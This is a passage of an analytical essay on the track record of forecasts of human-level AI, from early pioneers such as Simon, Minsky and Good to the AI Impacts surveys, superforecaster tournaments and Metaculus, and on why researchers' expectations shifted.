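| Simon, 1957 | a computer will be world chess champion within ten years | 1967 | missed; a computer first beat the champion in a match in 1997 |
| Simon, 1960 and 1965 | machines "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do" | 1980 or 1985 | missed |
| Good, 1962 | machines that design better machines set off an explosion in science | 1978 | missed |
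| Good, 1965 | an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century is "more probable than not" | 2000 | did not happen |
| Minsky, 1967 | the problem of creating AI "substantially solved" within a generation | about 1997 | missed |
| Minsky, 1970 (he denied saying it) | a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years | 1973–78 | missed |
| Good, 1970 | an ultraintelligent machine around 1994, give or take ten years | 2004 | missed |
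| Moravec, 1988 | computing power to match a brain in a supercomputer, then in a personal computer | 2010 and 2030 | both came early, by his estimate of the brain |
| Vinge, 1993 | greater-than-human intelligence not before 2005 or after 2030 | 2005–30 | first half correct, second half open |
| Moravec, 1999 | human-level machines, then machines that surpass people | 2040 and 2050 | open |

Writers usually date Simon's "any work" sentence to 1965, but Muehlhauser dates it to 1960. He doubts that Simon meant machines as capable as people, because Simon wrote in the same passage that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as manual work in rough surroundings. This reading is generous, because people can have a comparative advantage at a job even when machines do every job better. If a machine is ten times as productive as a person at accounting but only twice as productive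 at gardening, people have a comparative advantage at gardening. So Simon did claim that machines would be able to do all the work, and he was wrong. His prediction about manual work has held up better than his date, since machines are still worse at gardening than at accounting.

Good said only that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not to be built, so one failed forecast doesn't prove his odds were wrong. But he also gave specific timelines. In 1962 he expected an intelligence explosion in 16 years, at a cost of about $500 million, and by 1970 he expected to wait 24 years for an ultraintelligent machine.

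Minsky may never have made his most quoted forecast. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a Life magazine article about a Californian robot, quoted him as saying that a machine with average human intelligence would exist in "three to eight years". The machine would then teach itself and reach genius level within months. Other researchers told Darrach that this was a bit wishful and that it would take 15 years. Minsky later said that Darrach had made the quotation up. His denial is believable, because Darrach misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald" and wrote that the robot could explore the moon for months, although it could barely get down a straight corridor. The article also quotes Minsky as warning that people might never regain control from computers, but this quotation should be treated with the same caution.

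The denial does little to improve Minsky's record, since he had published the 1967 forecast under his own name. By 1982, according to American Heritage, he was calling AI "one of the hardest" problems science had ever undertaken. John McCarthy, another founder of the field, said in 1977 that it would take five to 500 years. That range is so wide that the forecast is very unlikely to be wrong, but it is also too wide to be of much use.

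Claude Shannon did better than any of them. In 1963 he wrote that machines cleverer than people were a long way off, if they ever came. Two years earlier he had suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a new type of computer, in which groups of components work together and no single component has a simple, easily described job. That fairly describes a modern neural network. Muehlhauser points out that most early papers on AI don't mention dates, and that doubters may have had less reason than optimists to write about timing.

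Moravec's forecasts about hardware have also held up well. In *Mind Children* he estimated that matching a brain would take about 10 trillion calculations a second. In 1998 he raised this to 100 trillion, but still expected cheap machines to reach it in the 2020s, because computers had been improving faster. A graphics card that sold for about $2,000 in 2025 can do roughly 100 trillion simple calculations a second. Machines that match people at everything did not arrive with the hardware, but Moravec had allowed until 2040 for them.

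### Always about twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, examined 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. About 36 percent of the dated predictions expected it 16 to 25 years later. Fifteen of the 95 had already failed by 2012, and these had clustered around a similar timeframe. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular idea that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. They found little support for it, since only 12 of 55 forecasters chose a date within five years of their own expected death.

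People who always answer "about twenty years" will be wrong until human-level AI is about twenty years away, and then they will be right by luck. So the clustering of forecasts around twenty years is a good reason to give such forecasts little weight, but it isn't evidence that AI will take longer than they say.

Armstrong and Sotala's other main conclusion, that experts' predictions look just like laypeople's, came from misreading a spreadsheet column, as Grace (2016) found in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*. The column recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction, such as by a model or by unexplained expert opinion, not whether the person was an expert. Good, Moravec and Kurzweil each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Sotala (2016) acknowledged the error and noted that Grace could spot it because the data were public.

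Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by field:

| Group | Expected AI in 10 to 25 years | Expected AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small, but their forecasts clearly differ. AGI researchers and futurists were the most likely to expect AI in 10 to 25 years, other AI researchers were less hopeful, and everyone else was much more doubtful. Most of the predicted dates have not yet passed, so it is too early to tell which group was most accurate.

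The collection is also narrow. AI Impacts later removed duplicates and other unsuitable entries, leaving 65 predictions. Muehlhauser found that about 70 percent of them came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists, and Kruel's interviews. By comparison, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) cites a count of around 1,300 public predictions by 2018, including survey answers.

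The early forecasters do seem to have been unusually hopeful. According to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, all six predictions from before 1980 gave a wait shorter than the overall median of 30 years. If early forecasters had been no different from later ones, the chance of this would have been 1 in 64. But these six people were not typical of their own time. As AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out, the median answer in Michie's 1972 poll was fifty years. Muehlhauser gives the poll's results as 27 percent for twenty years or less, 32 percent for twenty to fifty and 42 percent for more than fifty. (These percentages also suggest that the figures Müller and Bostrom took from Michie's graph were numbers of people.)

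### Tasks done ahead of schedule

In 2016 AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a good school essay. Alexander scored their answers in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*. Six milestones had come earlier than the median forecast and six had come later or were overdue. Only one result, AI's continued failure to beat people at the video game Angry Birds, fell outside the range that respondents were 90 percent sure of.

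When AI Impacts repeated the questions in 2022, the forecasts were much worse. By Alexander's count, nine milestones came early and none late, and eight of the nine came so early that respondents had given them less than a 10 percent chance. Five of them fell to ChatGPT, three months after the survey closed, when the median forecasts had been between four and ten years. (The grading is subjective, and Alexander's two tables disagree about whether AI had reached two other milestones.)

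Alexander suspects that respondents were choosing a wait that sounded reasonable for the difficulty of the task. Their median date moved three years later between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, halfway between the six years expected if they had always given the same wait and the zero expected if they had kept the same dates. For tasks of medium difficulty, an answer of five to ten years happened to be about right in 2016 but was badly wrong in 2022.

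The forecast that changed most was for when AI would prove theorems good enough for a top mathematics journal. Respondents in 2016 expected this in 2066, and those in 2022 expected it in 2037. If OpenAI's claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem holds up, even the 2022 forecast was about eleven years too late.

Forecasters with good track records also underestimated AI progress. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict the best AI score on a set of competition mathematics problems. They expected 12.7 percent by mid-2022, but the actual score was 50.3 percent. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 percent. OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported gold-level results in July 2025.

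The experts were less wrong than the superforecasters, although superforecasters have the better record on politics and economics. Hadshar reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that the superforecasters expected an advanced AI system by 2060 and the experts by 2046. This had to be a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test, answer expert questions, write good programs and learn a difficult video game. The superforecasters also gave a 1 percent chance that Bostrom would agree by 2030 that AGI exists. These forecasts are still open, and the superforecasters' early miss on mathematics doesn't prove that they will be wrong about the rest.

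Some of their long-range forecasts contradict each other. In a follow-up survey, their median chance of the world economy growing by more than 15 percent in a single year was 3.8 percent by 2070 but 3 percent by 2100, though the chance can't be lower by the later date. Hadshar notes that experts were even less consistent on these two questions.

The early failures probably contributed to the later ones. Muehlhauser found that few experts after about 1973 discussed human-level machines as a medium-term possibility, partly because they had learned from the field's mistakes. In the 2022 tournament, some teams cited the poor record of AI forecasts, including Kurzweil's, as a reason to expect later dates. That was sensible, but it didn't protect them from being too cautious.

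### People who changed their minds

Good changed his mind about the danger. He began his 1965 paper by saying that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. James Barrat, a documentary maker who wrote a book about the risks of AI, reported that in 1998 Good suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction", because competition between countries would make it impossible to stop machines from taking over. His change of mind had little to do with progress in AI, and his own forecasts had already failed or were about to.

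About five years later, Bart Selman, who co-chaired the AAAI panel, described a wider shift in *Intelligence Explosion*, his slides for a talk. He wrote that the panel had seen no great urgency and that AI researchers had considered outsiders' warnings alarmist, but that many researchers had since come to see human-level AI as approaching. He attributed the change mainly to machines starting to see and hear after more than fifty years of work. Researchers had developed planning and reasoning methods that relied on something else to supply a description of the world, and machine perception could now supply it. As an example of the earlier limitation, he said that the driverless car that won the 2005 desert race had driven "blind".

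Selman also credited deep learning, larger datasets and commercial interest on an unprecedented scale. He said that researchers had not expected deep learning to succeed and that many had given up on neural networks. The basic ideas dated from the 1980s but had needed several orders of magnitude more data and computing power, which he took as support for Moravec's argument about hardware.

Hinton and Bengio changed their minds in 2023, after decades of work on neural networks. Hinton left Google that May and told The New York Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or even further, but no longer did. He was impressed, among other things, that copies of a model can each learn something different and then share what they learned all at once, which brains cannot do. Bengio told the US Senate in July that human-level AI, once thought to be decades or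 even centuries away, might arrive within a few years or decades.

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra used a detailed model to estimate an even chance of transformative AI by 2050. In 2022, she moved that date to 2040.

### Dates that moved later

Forecasts haven't all moved in one direction. AI Impacts' respondents put the full automation of labour at 2136 in the 2016 survey and at 2164 in the 2022 survey, according to *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*. Meanwhile, their date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved one year earlier. The two forecasts are so similar that their moving in opposite directions suggests many respondents had no settled view.

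In October 2022, forecasters on the platform Metaculus predicted "weakly general AI" in 2028 and a more demanding version in 2040. They later brought the first date forward, then pushed it back between 2025 and 2026. By July 2026, the forecast for weakly general AI was August 2028, almost the same as in 2022, while the forecast for the more demanding version had moved from 2040 to October 2032.

The later date seems odd, because AI improved enormously in those years. The wording of the easier question may explain much of the delay. The question requires one system to pass a school exam, resolve ambiguous sentences, play a video game, pass a Turing test and explain its choices to the judges. Somebody has to arrange all this, and an AI company has little reason to do so.

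Metaculus has also done worse on AI than on other subjects. Alexander reports an analysis that compared its forecasts on 1,373 yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI, with Laplace's rule of succession. The forecasts beat the rule on AI too, but by only about 70 percent of the usual margin. The AI questions may have been harder.

### What moved opinion

Researchers can measure the effect of who is asked better than the other possible causes. AI Impacts found that people who volunteer a forecast in public give dates roughly a decade earlier than similar people in surveys. Among forecasts made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers, though these groups had only 13 and 16 members. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) estimates that asking people who are optimistic about the field could bring the median forward by around two decades.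 The HLMI date moved by only 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so even a modest change in who answered could explain part of that movement, though not why Hinton, Bengio or Cotra changed their minds.

New methods on their own seem to have had little effect on most researchers. Neural networks improved greatly between 2016 and 2022, yet the HLMI date hardly moved. The 2022 respondents even expected that AI wouldn't play poker well enough to win the World Series until 2027, although a program had beaten a former champion in 2019. Results can't change the forecasts of researchers who haven't noticed them, and ChatGPT was much harder to miss. The HLMI date moved sharply in the first survey after its release.

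But ChatGPT also set off a huge public debate, so surveys can't separate the effect of using it from the effect of reading about it. The debate of 2023 can't have been the only reason researchers changed their minds, because Selman described the shift among researchers around 2014, and Cotra revised her date before ChatGPT came out. Selman's account also doesn't show whether new methods or new abilities changed researchers' minds, because deep learning was the method that made machine perception work.

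LeCun knew the technology as well as Hinton and Bengio did and saw the same models, but he did not become alarmed, so seeing what AI could do was not enough to settle whether alarm was justified. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that forecasts of AI's effects depend less on technical knowledge than on beliefs about how history and technology develop. One of their examples is the historian Henry Adams, who in 1909, before computers existed, extrapolated from the growth of coal production and concluded that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Hinton has said that optimists and pessimists differ in temperament, and that he is "mildly depressed".

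Temperament explains the disagreement between Hinton and LeCun better than it explains Hinton's change of mind in 2023, unless his temperament also changed that year. LeCun also had a technical reason for his view, since he thought language models were the wrong approach.

The 1980s are evidence that money alone doesn't explain researchers' forecasts. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, yet Muehlhauser knew of only three published forecasts of human-level AI by individuals between 1971 and 1992, all based on extrapolating computing power. Companies could sell expert systems without promising a machine as clever as a person. Today's leading AI companies aim to build AGI, so their funding depends more directly on people believing that it is close.

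The evidence on whether employers influence researchers' forecasts is mixed. Fisher and Severini report that the investor Marc Andreessen has accused some of those who warn about AI of wanting rules that would protect their own companies. That charge doesn't fit Hinton, who gave up his job, or Bengio, who worked at a university. LeCun was working for Meta and stayed calm. But Field and colleagues found that researchers at leading AI companies took explosive growth more seriously than academics did. AI Impacts' surveys cannot show whether working at such a company changes people's forecasts or whether the companies attract people who already expect AGI soon. Only about 6 percent of the 2022 respondents had also answered in 2016, too few to follow people as they changed jobs.
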